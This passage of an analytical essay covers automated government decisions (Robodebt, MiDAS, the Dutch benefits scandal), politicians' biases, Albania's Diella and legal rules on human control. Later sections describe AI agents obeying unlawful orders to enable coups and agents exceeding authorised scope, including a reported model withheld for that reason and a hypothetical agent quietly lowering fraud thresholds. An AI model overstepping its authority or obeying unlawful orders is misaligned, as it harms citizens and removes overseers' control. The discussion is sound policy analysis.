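From 2013 the department also used a self-learning model that gave benefit applications a predictive score and sent the highest-scoring ones to staff for checking. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that the model had used nationality, recorded as Dutch or not Dutch, as one of its indicators between 2016 and 2018. The regulator judged this unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 fined the tax authority 2.75 million euros for this and other misuse of nationality data. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that staff who received a high-scoring application got no explanation of the score.

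The model and the strict rule caused different kinds of harm, as an invented example can show. Two groups each contain 1,000 families, and in each group 10% have paid 400 euros too little, like the mother above. Staff check 80 families across the two groups.

| Selection of families and recovery rule | Families who must repay, Dutch / not Dutch | Total repaid |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory selection (20 / 60 checks), all-or-nothing rule | 2 / 6 | €72,000 |
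| Equal selection (40 / 40 checks), all-or-nothing rule | 4 / 4 | €72,000 |
| Discriminatory selection (20 / 60 checks), proportionate rule | 2 / 6 | €2,880 |

Removing nationality from the model would have spread the losses more fairly but not reduced them. A proportionate rule would have removed 96% of the losses, but non-Dutch families would still have suffered most of the rest. They would also have had to answer a government that suspected them partly because of their nationality, which harms a family even if it has nothing to repay.

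The example leaves out that the anti-fraud team often started from a tip about a childcare agency, not from a score. Even a perfect model would not have protected that agency's customers. The count of 40,000 recognised victims does not show how many first came to the department's attention through the model, so many short accounts of the scandal are wrong to describe them all as victims of an algorithm.

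### Michigan's automated fraud findings

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency started using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. The program compared claimants' reports with employers' records. According to the claimants in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a federal lawsuit against agency officials and contractors, MiDAS sent a multiple-choice questionnaire when the two did not match. Anyone who failed to answer within ten days received a finding of fraud. The questionnaires often went to online accounts that people had stopped using when they found work.

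The claimants in that case also described a formula much like Robodebt's. MiDAS could spread a person's pay for a quarter evenly over its 13 weeks. A man who worked for five weeks and then lost his job would therefore appear to have earned money while he was claiming benefits.

The Michigan error was more serious in one respect. Fraud requires intent, so MiDAS was inferring dishonesty, whereas Robodebt's software inferred a debt from a lack of evidence. People accused of fraud in Michigan had to repay the benefit with interest and a penalty of up to four times the amount, and the agency could take the money from their wages and tax refunds.

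The agency stopped making fully automatic fraud findings in 2015. It then reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from the previous two years and reversed about 44,000 of them. Of the 40,195 that the software had made alone, 85% were wrong. Staff had taken some part in the other 22,589, and 44% of those were wrong. The agency refunded about 21 million dollars.

State leaders wanted to replace an ageing computer system and catch more fraud, and the agency had reduced its staff. The agency's income from penalties rose steeply, which a manager could mistake for success without knowing how many fraud findings were false. Contractors wrote the program, but the agency decided what should count as fraud. Frontline staff did not see the fully automated cases before the notices went out. Claimants who tried to reach a person often failed because the agency did not answer most calls to its helpline, as Michigan's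 Auditor General found in 2016.

The courts took years to provide a remedy. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people could claim damages from the state for seizing their property without due process. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement a few months later. By 2025, the agency was preparing to replace MiDAS. Michigan held no inquiry comparable to the Australian royal commission, so much less is known about what its senior officials had heard and when.

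### Was a human missing?

One common explanation of these failures is that software made the decisions and nobody checked them. Anastasopoulos gives a version of this explanation, arguing partly from cases of automated eligibility decisions and sanctions that when governments replace officials with AI, they lose the discretion of someone who has to give reasons and can answer for them.

The best evidence that involving staff reduces errors comes from Michigan, where the error rate was about half as high when staff took part. But staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so we can't attribute the whole difference to them. Even with staff involved, 44% of fraud findings were wrong, which is a terrible result. At that rate, staff handling all 62,784 cases would still have wrongly accused about 27,600 people.

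Robodebt supports the explanation in part. The designers removed the officer who used to look for payslips, and averaging cannot replace a payslip. However, the scheme had several versions, and all of them used averaging. BTW Media, an online publication, describes a manual stage that began in 2015, followed by the online system of 2016 and later changes that gave staff a larger part. Staff instructed to apply the average would produce the same debt of 7,200 dollars as the software.

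In the Netherlands, people were involved in nearly every step. Staff checked the applications that the model selected, members of the anti-fraud team chose which agencies to pursue, and judges heard the appeals. They mostly applied the same strict rule, so more human review would have helped only if the reviewers had been free to depart from it.

A current Australian case shows the same problem. *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, a Vietnamese news report from Tin Tức, summarises a warning from the Centre for Public Integrity, an Australian research organisation, about a tool that sets older people's level of home care. The tool often underestimates what people need, and the assessors who meet them may not correct the result. A human is involved in each of these cases but has less effective discretion than an indifferent official with a paper form would have.

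### Did people higher up choose or defend the rule?

The rival explanation is that people at higher levels chose a bad rule, or defended it after they had reason to doubt it. This fits Robodebt well. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, officials knew about the averaging and had legal advice against it, and the Department of Finance must have understood that the savings depended on it. When the public complained, the department running Robodebt hired PricewaterhouseCoopers to review the scheme. The Commission found it more likely than not that a senior manager then told the consultants not to deliver a final report.

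It also fits the Dutch recovery rule, which the department defended and the Council of State upheld. It fits the Dutch risk model less well. Ministers asked for more fraud checks, but the choice of indicators was a technical decision made at a lower level. That case is closer to the theory that designers gain discretion when an agency automates. In Robodebt, by contrast, the designers needed approval from two departments and a Cabinet committee, and officials misled others to get it.

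The explanation is plausible for Michigan but less certain. Somebody at the agency decided that silence should count as fraud, and the agency kept the rule for nearly two years. Without sworn evidence from the people in charge, we cannot tell whether they defended a rule they knew was failing or did not look at the results.

The two explanations are complementary, because automation affects how many people a bad rule reaches. Manual reviews were slow and expensive, which limited how many people averaging could harm. barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) quotes a figure of about 20,000 manual reviews a year before Robodebt. At that rate, officers would have completed about 87,000 reviews in the scheme's four years and four months. Even if every one of those reviews had produced an unlawful debt, Robodebt would still have affected about five times as many people, 433,000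 in total.

An agency that wants to avoid another Robodebt therefore needs someone with the power to stop the rule, and assigning a reviewer to each case does not meet that need. Many of the 57 recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme address this problem, including attaching legal advice to budget proposals, consulting frontline staff when new programmes are designed and giving officials a legal duty to assist the Ombudsman. By February 2026 the government had implemented the main recommendations on legal advice and the Ombudsman, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. A determined official could still leave a document out, but more people would now be able to notice.

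### Evidence from failures

Inquiries are very good at establishing a sequence of events. Only the dates of the legal advice, the ministerial briefing and the Cabinet proposal could show that the reference to averaging disappeared between February and March 2015. Inquiries can also establish who knew what, which researchers hardly ever attempt in field studies of frontline staff.

An inquiry's conclusions depend on its powers and the question it asks, so the findings on the Robodebt scheme contradict each other less than they may seem to. In 2021 a Federal Court judge, approving the settlement, called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration" but saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful. The royal commission, which had thousands of internal documents and held months of hearings, found dishonesty. The National Anti-Corruption Commission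 heard more than 40 witnesses and found corrupt conduct by two people. It explained that serious maladministration is often not corruption in the legal sense.

Witnesses have reasons to protect themselves, and in 2025 they were describing meetings from ten years earlier. Investigators also know the outcome. A sentence about legislation in a ministerial briefing looks like an obvious warning to someone who has read about the debts, but a minister with 51 proposals may have passed over it as one detail among hundreds.

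Governments set up inquiries after disasters, so inquiries cannot show how often comparable systems work. The software behind most Dutch child benefit decisions, for example, has had no such inquiry. Suppose 100 agencies automate decisions without individual review, 100 others keep a reviewer, and three systems fail in each group. Investigators who examined only the three failures in the first group would find that every one lacked a reviewer, although reviewers made no difference to the failure rate. The same objection applies to the finding that senior officials defended a bad rule, since officials also defend rules that turn out to be sound.

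To estimate how much either factor raises the risk, researchers would need a list of automated systems that includes the unremarkable and successful ones, with error rates from random checks of their decisions. Michigan produced something close to this for one system when it reviewed its fraud findings. But it did so only after people had sued, and it checked only the people it had accused, so the review could not measure how much fraud the software had missed.

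## Evidence on ministers, politicians and senior officials

An inquiry can establish what a minister knew about one failed scheme, but not how ministers usually decide. Researchers can't compare thousands of ministers' decisions about similar people, as they did with bail judges. A caseworker who handles twenty files a day decides about 4,400 cases in 220 working days. A minister may decide only once in her career how long claimants have to report a new job, and no colleague decides an equivalent case.

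People also disagree about the purpose of such a decision, even when they accept the same facts. Its results are slow to appear. By the time the Australian government conceded that Robodebt's averaging was unlawful, the minister who had taken the scheme to Cabinet was prime minister. Senior authorities can also change the rules that everyone else applies.

Real decisions at this level are hard to compare, so most of the direct evidence comes from experiments in which politicians and policy staff solve hypothetical problems.

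### Danish councillors and the better school

Danish city councils run schools, elderly care and road maintenance, and often argue about whether private firms should do some of this work. In November 2014, a research team that included Julian Christensen of Aarhus University invited all 2,445 city councillors to take a survey, and 954 did. The councillors first gave their views on public and private provision. Later they saw how many parents were satisfied and dissatisfied with each of two schools, and had to say which school did better.

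The answer required some arithmetic. In an invented example with the same satisfaction rates as the experiment, 126 of 150 parents are satisfied with the first school and 300 of 400 with the second. The second school has more satisfied parents, but the first has the higher rate, 84% against 75%.

When the researchers called the suppliers A and B, about three-quarters of the councillors chose correctly, whatever their views on privatisation. Other councillors saw the same numbers with the suppliers labelled "public" and "private". Across this experiment and a similar one on roads, those whose views matched the result were right 84–98% of the time. Those whose views conflicted with it most were right only 38–61% of the time, and the lower figure is worse than chance. Aarhus University's *Attitudes trump facts in Danish politics* reports the same pattern for a third service, rehabilitation after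 surgery, and largely the same results among voters.

The rehabilitation experiment also tested whether more evidence helps. Councillors saw one, three or five comparisons, all favouring the same provider. When the private provider did better, the gap in correct answers between its strongest supporters and strongest opponents grew from 28 percentage points with one comparison to 50 with five. This happened mostly because supporters read the figures more accurately, while opponents, who most needed the help, hardly improved. The widening was statistically clear only with five comparisons and only when the private provider did better, so we should not conclude that more evidence makes politicians worse at interpreting it.

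Councillors with good reason to think that public schools do well might discount one surprising table, much as a police officer may sensibly trust her own judgement over a system's recommendation. But they were asked only which supplier did better in the figures shown, and this more charitable explanation doesn't account for the gap growing as evidence accumulated. Christensen told the university that "politics is based on attitudes and emotions". That fairly describes how politicians choose goals, and a councillor may prefer a public school for reasons unrelated to parents' satisfaction, but attitudes and emotions are harder to defend as a basis for judging which of two percentages is larger.

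### Members of parliament and a failing loan scheme

Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and compared their answers with those of citizens. According to Good Authority's *This fallacy helps explain why Republicans have pursued such unpopular policies*, they interviewed several hundred legislators face to face, so assistants could not answer in the legislators' place. The results for each task are in the study's *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*.

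One task was a well-known problem about a disease that threatens 600 people. In the usual version, some participants choose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. Others choose between 400 certain deaths and a two-in-three chance that all 600 die. The choices are identical, but the second wording emphasises the losses.

| Share choosing each option | Politicians | Citizens |
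|---|---|---|
| Risky option, outcomes worded as gains | 41% | 36% |
| Risky option, outcomes worded as losses | 80% | 71% |
| More money for a loan scheme 50 million dollars short | 86% | 72% |
| More money for a loan scheme 200 million dollars short | 81% | 70% |
| Economic plan described as existing policy | 67% | 64% |

The first two rows are the most convincing. The wording changed which option a large share of politicians preferred, and the effect was about as strong as it was for citizens. An official who writes "400 will die" in a briefing instead of "200 will live" could therefore influence a minister's choice without changing the facts.

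The loan task is harder to interpret. In it, the government had lent small businesses 500 million dollars and had recovered either 450 million or 300 million, depending on the version of the task. The department asked for another 100 million and forecast that this would recover both the shortfall and the new money. Across both versions, 84% of politicians agreed, compared with 71% of citizens. Sheffer and colleagues see this as a stronger tendency among politicians to escalate commitment, which means putting more into a failing project because of what one has already spent.

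But if past spending had driven the votes, the larger shortfall should have attracted more support. It attracted slightly less, and chance could explain the difference. Anyone who believed the department's forecast also had a good reason to agree, since 100 million dollars would bring back 150 million in one version and 300 million in the other. The politicians may have trusted the forecast more than the citizens did. That would be a different weakness, which a minister could reduce by asking how accurate the department's earlier forecasts had been.

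Politicians also tended to favour whatever policy was already in place. They chose between an economic plan offering 3% growth with a 3% budget deficit and one offering 5% growth with a 5% deficit. When the researchers described the 3% plan as existing policy, 69% of politicians chose it, but only 34% did when it was described as the alternative. Citizens behaved similarly, so this is better evidence that politicians share the bias than that they have it more strongly.

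The politicians also did not seem especially short-sighted. They chose between 10 million dollars for a community centre within six months and a larger sum after two years. Those who answered consistently were willing to wait once the later sum reached about 14.3 million on average, compared with 14.6 million for citizens. In the loan task, some politicians read that an election was a month away and reporters wanted to know how they would vote, but this made no clear difference to their answers. The experiment provides little evidence about how ministers behave under threat of losing office, because real elections put much more pressure on a politician than a sentence in an interview.

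### Policy staff and the minimum wage

Ministers see most evidence only after officials have selected and summarised it. *Biased Policy Professionals* (Banuri, Dercon and Gauri, 2019) tested whether such officials read evidence neutrally. The study surveyed 2,053 World Bank staff and 825 staff of the Department for International Development, which managed British foreign aid at the time.

Banuri and colleagues showed participants a table of four numbers and asked which of two conclusions the numbers supported. For a fifth of participants, the table was about a skin cream and whether patients' rashes had improved. For the rest, the same numbers were counts of places where the incomes of the poorest 40% rose or fell, comparing places that had raised the minimum wage with places that had not. The researchers chose the numbers so that anyone who looked at only one row or column would get the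 wrong answer. They also asked participants, on a scale from 1 to 10, whether incomes should be more equal.

The staff showed confirmation bias related to their political views, despite working for organisations that require impartiality. Their errors were connected to their views on inequality, which suggests bias. A lower score on the minimum-wage question would be weak evidence by itself, because that story is more complicated than the one about the cream. The staff were also influenced by whether outcomes were worded as gains or losses.

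In a follow-up, a small group of British aid staff answered the questions alone, then again after briefly discussing them in pairs. A World Bank brief on the research reports that accuracy on the confirmation-bias question improved by 12% and that the bias towards past spending disappeared. The effect of wording remained, perhaps because the choice between a certain and a risky outcome has no right answer. Some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions twice.

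Discussion probably helps less when everyone already agrees. Banuri and colleagues cite research showing that American judges vote more ideologically when they sit with like-minded colleagues. They also observe that policy staff are often good at finding sympathetic reviewers and at burying questionable assumptions in footnotes.

A minister could use a language model in place of the second person in the discussion. The model could easily do the division that a quarter of the councillors got wrong. But she could also rephrase her question until she liked the answer. If extra evidence mostly helps people who already agree with it, a longer briefing from a model will not change many minds.

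*Algorithmic Government* (Henderson and Scrimgeour, 2026), a discussion paper from a New Zealand think tank, recommends that officials record their own judgement before they see a machine's recommendation. That may help a caseworker, but a minister with firm opinions would then have a written position to defend. She may do better to write down beforehand what evidence would change her mind.

### Albania's AI minister

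Governments use AI much less for policy than for services. Henderson and Scrimgeour cite a European Union analysis of 250 public-sector cases, which mainly used AI to support public services and internal management. Relatively few used it to assist policy decisions. Informal use may be more common, because a count of official projects would miss a minister who privately asks a chatbot to improve a speech.

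The most famous exception is Diella, a program to which Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave the title of minister in September 2025. It had started earlier that year as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government's website, where it helped people obtain official documents. Albania's national information society agency created Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI (Pérez, 2026, *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*).

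Rama announced that Diella would manage and award all public tenders and make them "100%" free of corruption. Reporter.gr's *Ράμα* noted at the time that the government had given no details of human oversight or of how it would prevent manipulation. In a later interview, quoted in Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026), Rama defended the idea by saying that technology has no friends, does not accept coffee and does not fear reprisals, which would be an advantage in what he called a country of cousins.

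Even if a program has no relatives to favour, the people who choose its criteria, enter the bids and maintain it may. Besmir Semanaj, an IT specialist, told Deutsche Welle that Diella was "just a chatbot, not an autonomous system", and that the public did not know what data it relied on or who was responsible for maintaining it. Transcend's *Ready or Not, AI Government Is Already Here* (2026) reprints his comments. They are one outside expert's opinion, but they fit the program's documented work, which is helping people with public documents. Its role in awarding tenders has only been announced.

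Humans still make the decisions about Diella itself. The president's decree on the new cabinet made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. The actress Anila Bisha, whose face and voice the avatar uses, sued the government for a million euros, arguing that her contract covered the website assistant but not a minister. An administrative court in Tirana refused to suspend Diella immediately but allowed the case to continue, according to Ta Nea.

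In September 2026 Pérez reported that the AI minister had become entangled in an affair over public tenders. Giving a program a minister's title had not kept it away from the kind of scandal Rama wanted to end, although the report does not show that the software chose any winner. A week later, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026), Rama told the United Nations General Assembly that Albania had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable. This aim is more modest than awarding every tender and closer to what the program did before it had a title.

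### Drafting rules in the United States and the Emirates

Drawing on department records and staff interviews, ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the United States Department of Transportation planned to have Google's Gemini draft federal regulations. According to the report, the department had presented the plan to employees and had already used AI on an aviation rule that was not yet published. The plan was therefore partly in use, but one unpublished draft is far from a working system for transport regulation.

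When a model drafts a rule for an American agency, the agency normally still has to publish the proposal, consider the public's comments and explain its decision, and a responsible official has to approve the rule. A court can strike the rule down if the explanation is inadequate. But the model's draft already contains many choices, such as which firms to exempt or what counts as a serious defect. Staff who must finish quickly may correct only the errors they notice, and the official who approves the rule may never learn that nobody consciously chose a particular exemption.

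The United Arab Emirates announced a broader plan in April 2025, when its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office. According to the Financial Times, the government wanted AI to help write new laws and to review and amend existing ones. It expected the system to make lawmaking up to 70% faster. This forecast covers only speed, which is easier to improve than the quality of laws. The cabinet still proposes federal laws, and the country's rulers approve them.

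In the Emirates, a system that tracks the effects of laws could speed up the slow feedback that makes senior decisions difficult. Ministers might learn within months, for example, that a new deadline was penalising people who had done nothing wrong. But the Danish experiments suggest that some ministers would misread the figures.

The Emirates and the United States also differ in who can object. An American agency has to respond to outsiders' objections before its rule takes effect, and opponents can then sue. Where a legislature has less power to reject a government's proposals, faster drafting gives officials inside the government less time to notice a problem.

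### Agents that obey too readily

When AI only drafts documents, staff still have to carry them out. AI agents could do that too, so a leader who relied on them would need fewer people to cooperate with her. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that this removes an old check on power. Leaders who wanted to break the law have usually needed help from soldiers and officials, who could refuse, delay or warn others. AI systems loyal to one leader could do the same work without resisting or warning anyone.

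A simple calculation shows why the number of people matters. Suppose a minister unlawfully orders an agency to cut off benefits in districts that voted against her. If n employees have to know about the order, and each independently has a probability p of reporting it, then

chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of 200 employees has a 2% probability of acting, the chance that at least one does is about 98%. If five people supervise agents that do the rest of the work, the chance falls to about 10%, although each person is as brave as before. Real employees take cues from one another and fear the same superior, so they are not independent. The 98% figure is therefore too optimistic, but the drop is still likely to be large.

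Copies of one model are even less independent. If one copy complies with the order, the copies in other offices probably will too. Developers could also train a model to refuse clearly unlawful orders, and it might then do so more reliably than frightened employees. Whether agents weaken the check therefore depends partly on who decides what they will refuse. A leader who can replace the model or rewrite its instructions can also remove its refusals.

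Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, place this danger in a wider argument about AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of decision. They borrow the idea of a narrow corridor between a state that is too strong and one that is too weak, and think automating officials' discretion is one way a society could leave that corridor. More powerful surveillance and control could produce a "despotic Leviathan", while private groups with powerful AI could leave the state unable to govern. Like Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, they are arguing about the future and cannot show how likely the outcome is.

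An agency can lose staff who might object to improper orders even if no one plans to seize power. Transcend reports that the United States General Services Administration, which manages federal property and purchasing, announced plans in April 2026 to automate a million work hours a year after cutting nearly 40% of its staff. Managers may only want to save money, but each departure removes someone who might have objected.

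### Agents that exceed their authority

The opposite danger is an agent that does more than anyone asked. In September 2026 Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In the company's internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users had authorised. The problem was serious enough for a leading developer to hold back a product, but the tests did not involve government work, so they do not show how often an agent in a ministry would exceed its authorised scope.

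The difficulty for a senior official is that her instructions are broad. A caseworker might ask an agent to check one date, while a minister is more likely to ask for "savings in the benefits budget before the summer". An agent with access to the agency's systems could save money by lowering the score at which investigators get a file, or by no longer sending the letters that tell claimants about good cause. The minister may have the power to order such changes, but she has not done so, and she might learn of them only from complaints.

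An agency has to choose between the two dangers only if obedience means doing whatever the minister says. In that case, an agent that follows orders more strictly is less likely to exceed them but more likely to carry out an unlawful one. The minister's authority also has limits, however, and an agent that respected them would refuse to cut off hostile districts for the same reason that it would not lower a threshold on its own initiative.

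This works best for clear cases. Officials disagreed for years about whether Robodebt's averaging was lawful, and language models can contradict themselves on difficult legal questions. An agent that refused every doubtful instruction would halt an office's work. It would also let the company that trained it overrule an elected government on questions that reasonable lawyers dispute. The agent would do better to stop and refer doubtful orders to a person outside the minister's chain of command, with a record that neither the minister nor the agent can erase.

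### Human staff fail in both ways too

One reply is that these comparisons make human staff look better than they are. Some employees helped run Robodebt's averaging even though they thought it was illegal, and a senior official misled the Ombudsman investigating it. People have long obeyed unlawful orders and exceeded their authority, so an AI agent that occasionally does either might still be an improvement.

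The reply is right that nobody should compare an agent with an ideal civil servant, but it is less effective against the argument about numbers. Robodebt's objectors failed to stop the scheme, but their objections left evidence for the later inquiry. A check can work even when most people obey, if one of the others speaks to a court, a journalist or an ombudsman. An official who exceeds her authority usually does so in her own part of the agency, whereas an agent with wide access could repeat the same mistake in every file within hours.

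Agents have one possible advantage here, because software can record each instruction and action. An official can give an improper order by telephone and later deny it. An independent body that keeps the agents' records may find such an order more easily than an inquiry that relies on witnesses' memories ten years later. The advantage disappears if the minister's own office keeps the records.

Before replacing staff with AI agents, an agency could give both the same simulated orders, some plainly lawful, some plainly unlawful and some doubtful, and count how often each group complied, refused or asked for advice. It should vary who gives the order and how urgently, since people find it harder to refuse a minister than a colleague. It should count refusals of lawful orders as carefully as compliance with unlawful ones, because a civil service also escapes democratic control when its officials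 or programs block a policy that voters chose.

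## Legal requirements for human control and whether they work

Lawmakers have rarely waited for such tests before regulating. Most laws on automated decisions require a person in the process, but they differ on who that person is, when they must act, and whether they can stop the system or only change a single result. Courts also apply older rules of administrative law to software, though judges developed them for human officials.

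### Germany's limit on automating discretion

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act allows a machine to issue an administrative decision on its own only if a legal provision permits this and the law leaves no discretion or margin of judgement (Lexmea, *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*). The section has applied since 1 January 2017, according to Ludwigs and Velling.

Discretion here means choosing among legal consequences. The by-law on rotten fruit requires an official to choose among three, so a program could not make that decision alone. A margin of judgement is room to assess whether a rule's condition is met, and courts review that assessment only to a limited extent. German courts rarely recognise such a margin. They normally decide for themselves what a vague word means, and defer to officials only in special fields such as exam marking. Deciding whether fruit is rotten,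 or whether a claimant had good cause for a late report, can therefore take a lot of judgement even when the official has no legal margin. Read literally, section 35a would let a legislature hand either question to a program.

The legislature must act before an agency automates anything. For instance, *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* (Gesetze Bayern) allows broadcasters to issue licence-fee notices automatically where no discretion exists. Tax and social-benefit law have looser rules. Agencies in these areas may fully automate a decision unless something in the case calls for an official, and they choose for themselves whether to do so (Guckelberger 2024, *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen*). Whoever decides which cases call for an official therefore has considerable influence over whose cases officials handle.

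Section 35a can't stop a parliament from removing the discretion first, as the Dutch parliament did for student grants in 1986. It also covers only decisions that a machine makes entirely alone, so an official who accepts every proposal within seconds satisfies it. According to a draft in the Austrian Parliament on fully automated decisions, Austria's general law on administrative procedure required a human to approve each official decision. That rule covers more decisions, but an official can also satisfy it with an approval that takes a second.

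### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions exist for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Public agencies will mostly rely on the last exception.

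In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that the word "solely" does not exempt every score that a person looks at before deciding, although it had seemed to. The case is usually called SCHUFA, after the German credit agency that calculated how likely people were to repay. Lenders decided whether to give them loans. An applicant who had been refused a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score, and SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision.

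The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it (ruling quoted by Michalsons). This depended on the German court's factual finding that a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases" (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The court was also worried that there would otherwise be a gap in protection. The lender could not explain a formula it did not have, and SCHUFA, which had the formula, would have had no duty to explain it under the rules on automated decisions.

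Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duties under Article 22 therefore fall on both the body that makes the score and the lender. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. The case then went back to the German court to decide whether a national exemption allowed the scoring.

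The SCHUFA ruling matters for public agencies because they also use predictive scores. If one office calculates a fraud score and another stops benefits whenever the score is high, the first office may legally have made the decision. The court did not say how often people must follow a score before they "draw strongly" on it. Polish job-centre clerks, who changed about one category in 170, seem similar to the lenders in that case, unlike the American judges who rejected more than half of the recommendations to detain.

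The United Kingdom has kept a version of the GDPR but loosened its limits on solely automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". Agencies may make most kinds of significant decision this way, provided they tell the person affected, let her put her case and contest the result, and give her access to a human reviewer. The limits are stricter for sensitive data, such as health records, so an agency would find it harder to automate a disability claim than a penalty for a late report. The Act also lets a minister specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement, and therefore how closely a caseworker must consider a decision before the law treats it as hers.

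### Designing software so that people can overrule it

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk uses include deciding who gets essential public benefits and many applications in policing, migration and the courts.

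These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that the rules for stand-alone systems, which include most of those used in public administration, were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved that date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. A benefits agency that introduces a scoring system in 2027 and does not significantly change its design may have until 2030 to comply.

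The same regulation weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who worked with AI understood it well enough, but now they have to take measures to help those staff learn about it. The regulation kept the requirement to choose trained overseers for high-risk systems but postponed it, along with other rules.

The Act's definition of AI leaves a larger gap, because the recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. The program that compares two dates would probably fall outside the Act, and so would Robodebt's averaging, which was simple division. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, covers automated processing of personal data by any method.

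### Canadian and American rules for their own agencies

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is binding on federal agencies, and their duties increase with the likely impact of a decision. Before using a system, an agency completes a questionnaire that places it at one of four impact levels. At the two lower levels, software may decide alone. At the two higher levels, the 2021 version required agencies to include specific points where people could intervene and to have a human make the final decision. The agency's most senior official had to approve systems at the third level, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, had to approve those at the fourth. Few other arrangements involve senior authorities before a system affects any citizen. However, agencies fill in the questionnaire themselves and have an incentive to give answers that lead to a lower level.

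In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Federal agencies must test these systems and assess their impact before using them, then monitor them, train their operators, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. An agency must stop using a system that doesn't meet these requirements, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver. The memorandum does not cover state agencies, such as the one that ran MiDAS in Michigan, or the state courts that use bail scores. It gives claimants no right to sue, and a later administration can replace it.

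| | Who must act | When | Power to change or stop decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 35a | Legislature | Before automation | Can refuse to permit it |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Whoever makes the decision or a decisive score | Before use, and when a person contests a result | Reviewer can change one result |
| UK Act of 2025 | Agency | Mostly after the decision | Reviewer can change one result |
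| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Provider, then the agency's overseers | During design, then in daily use | Overseers can reverse an output or stop the system |
| Canada's directive (2021 version) | Senior officials, then caseworkers | Before launch, then before each high-impact decision | Senior officials can refuse approval, and caseworkers decide the case |
| US memorandum | Agency and its chief AI officer | Before and during use | Agency must stop a system that falls short, unless the officer waives the rule |

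### Keeping an open mind

Common-law countries such as England and Australia also have a much older rule that an official given discretion by statute must not fetter it. She may have a policy, but she must not bind herself in advance so that she can no longer consider a case that deserves different treatment.

The leading English case is *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*, which the House of Lords decided in 1970. A ministry gave grants for industrial equipment but refused them for any item costing less than 25 pounds. British Oxygen had spent over four million pounds on gas cylinders that cost about 20 pounds each. It lost because the ministry had listened to its arguments before applying the policy. Lord Reid said that an authority could adopt a policy so precise that it amounted to a rule, as long as the decision-maker did not "shut his ears" to someone with something new to say.

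An agency whose program has no field for the claimant's letter is likewise failing to consider what the claimant has to say. If the statute gives the agency discretion over the penalty, the agency would need to add a way for the case to reach an official who reads the letter and can depart from the program's result. The same rule applies when a manager has forbidden a caseworker to disagree with a score, so having a person in the process is not enough to satisfy it.

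Like section 35a, the rule protects discretion that the statute grants, but it does not ban automation, and a court applies it only after someone has sued. It does not help where the statute leaves nothing to decide. A Dutch driver caught by a speed camera, for example, could not have complained that the agency had fettered its discretion to reduce the fine, because the law gave the agency no such discretion.

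### The letter that was not a decision

The Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) raised the more basic question of whether a machine's output is a decision at all. Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about 1.157 million Australian dollars, of which about 335,000 was interest for late payment. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. The officer handling the request typed some details into a template for bulk letters and did not read the letter before it went out. The letter said the office would accept about 839,000 dollars, which it described as including interest. Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed money from his bank and paid on time. The tax office later said it had never made a decision about the interest, and in 2016 it cancelled only a very small part of it.

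All three judges thought the letter naturally meant that the payment would settle the whole debt, but two of them ruled against Pintarich. They held that a decision to cancel interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The officer had reached no conclusion about the interest, and he wrongly believed that he had no authority over amounts above 75,000 dollars. The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair but thought such a situation unlikely to arise very often.

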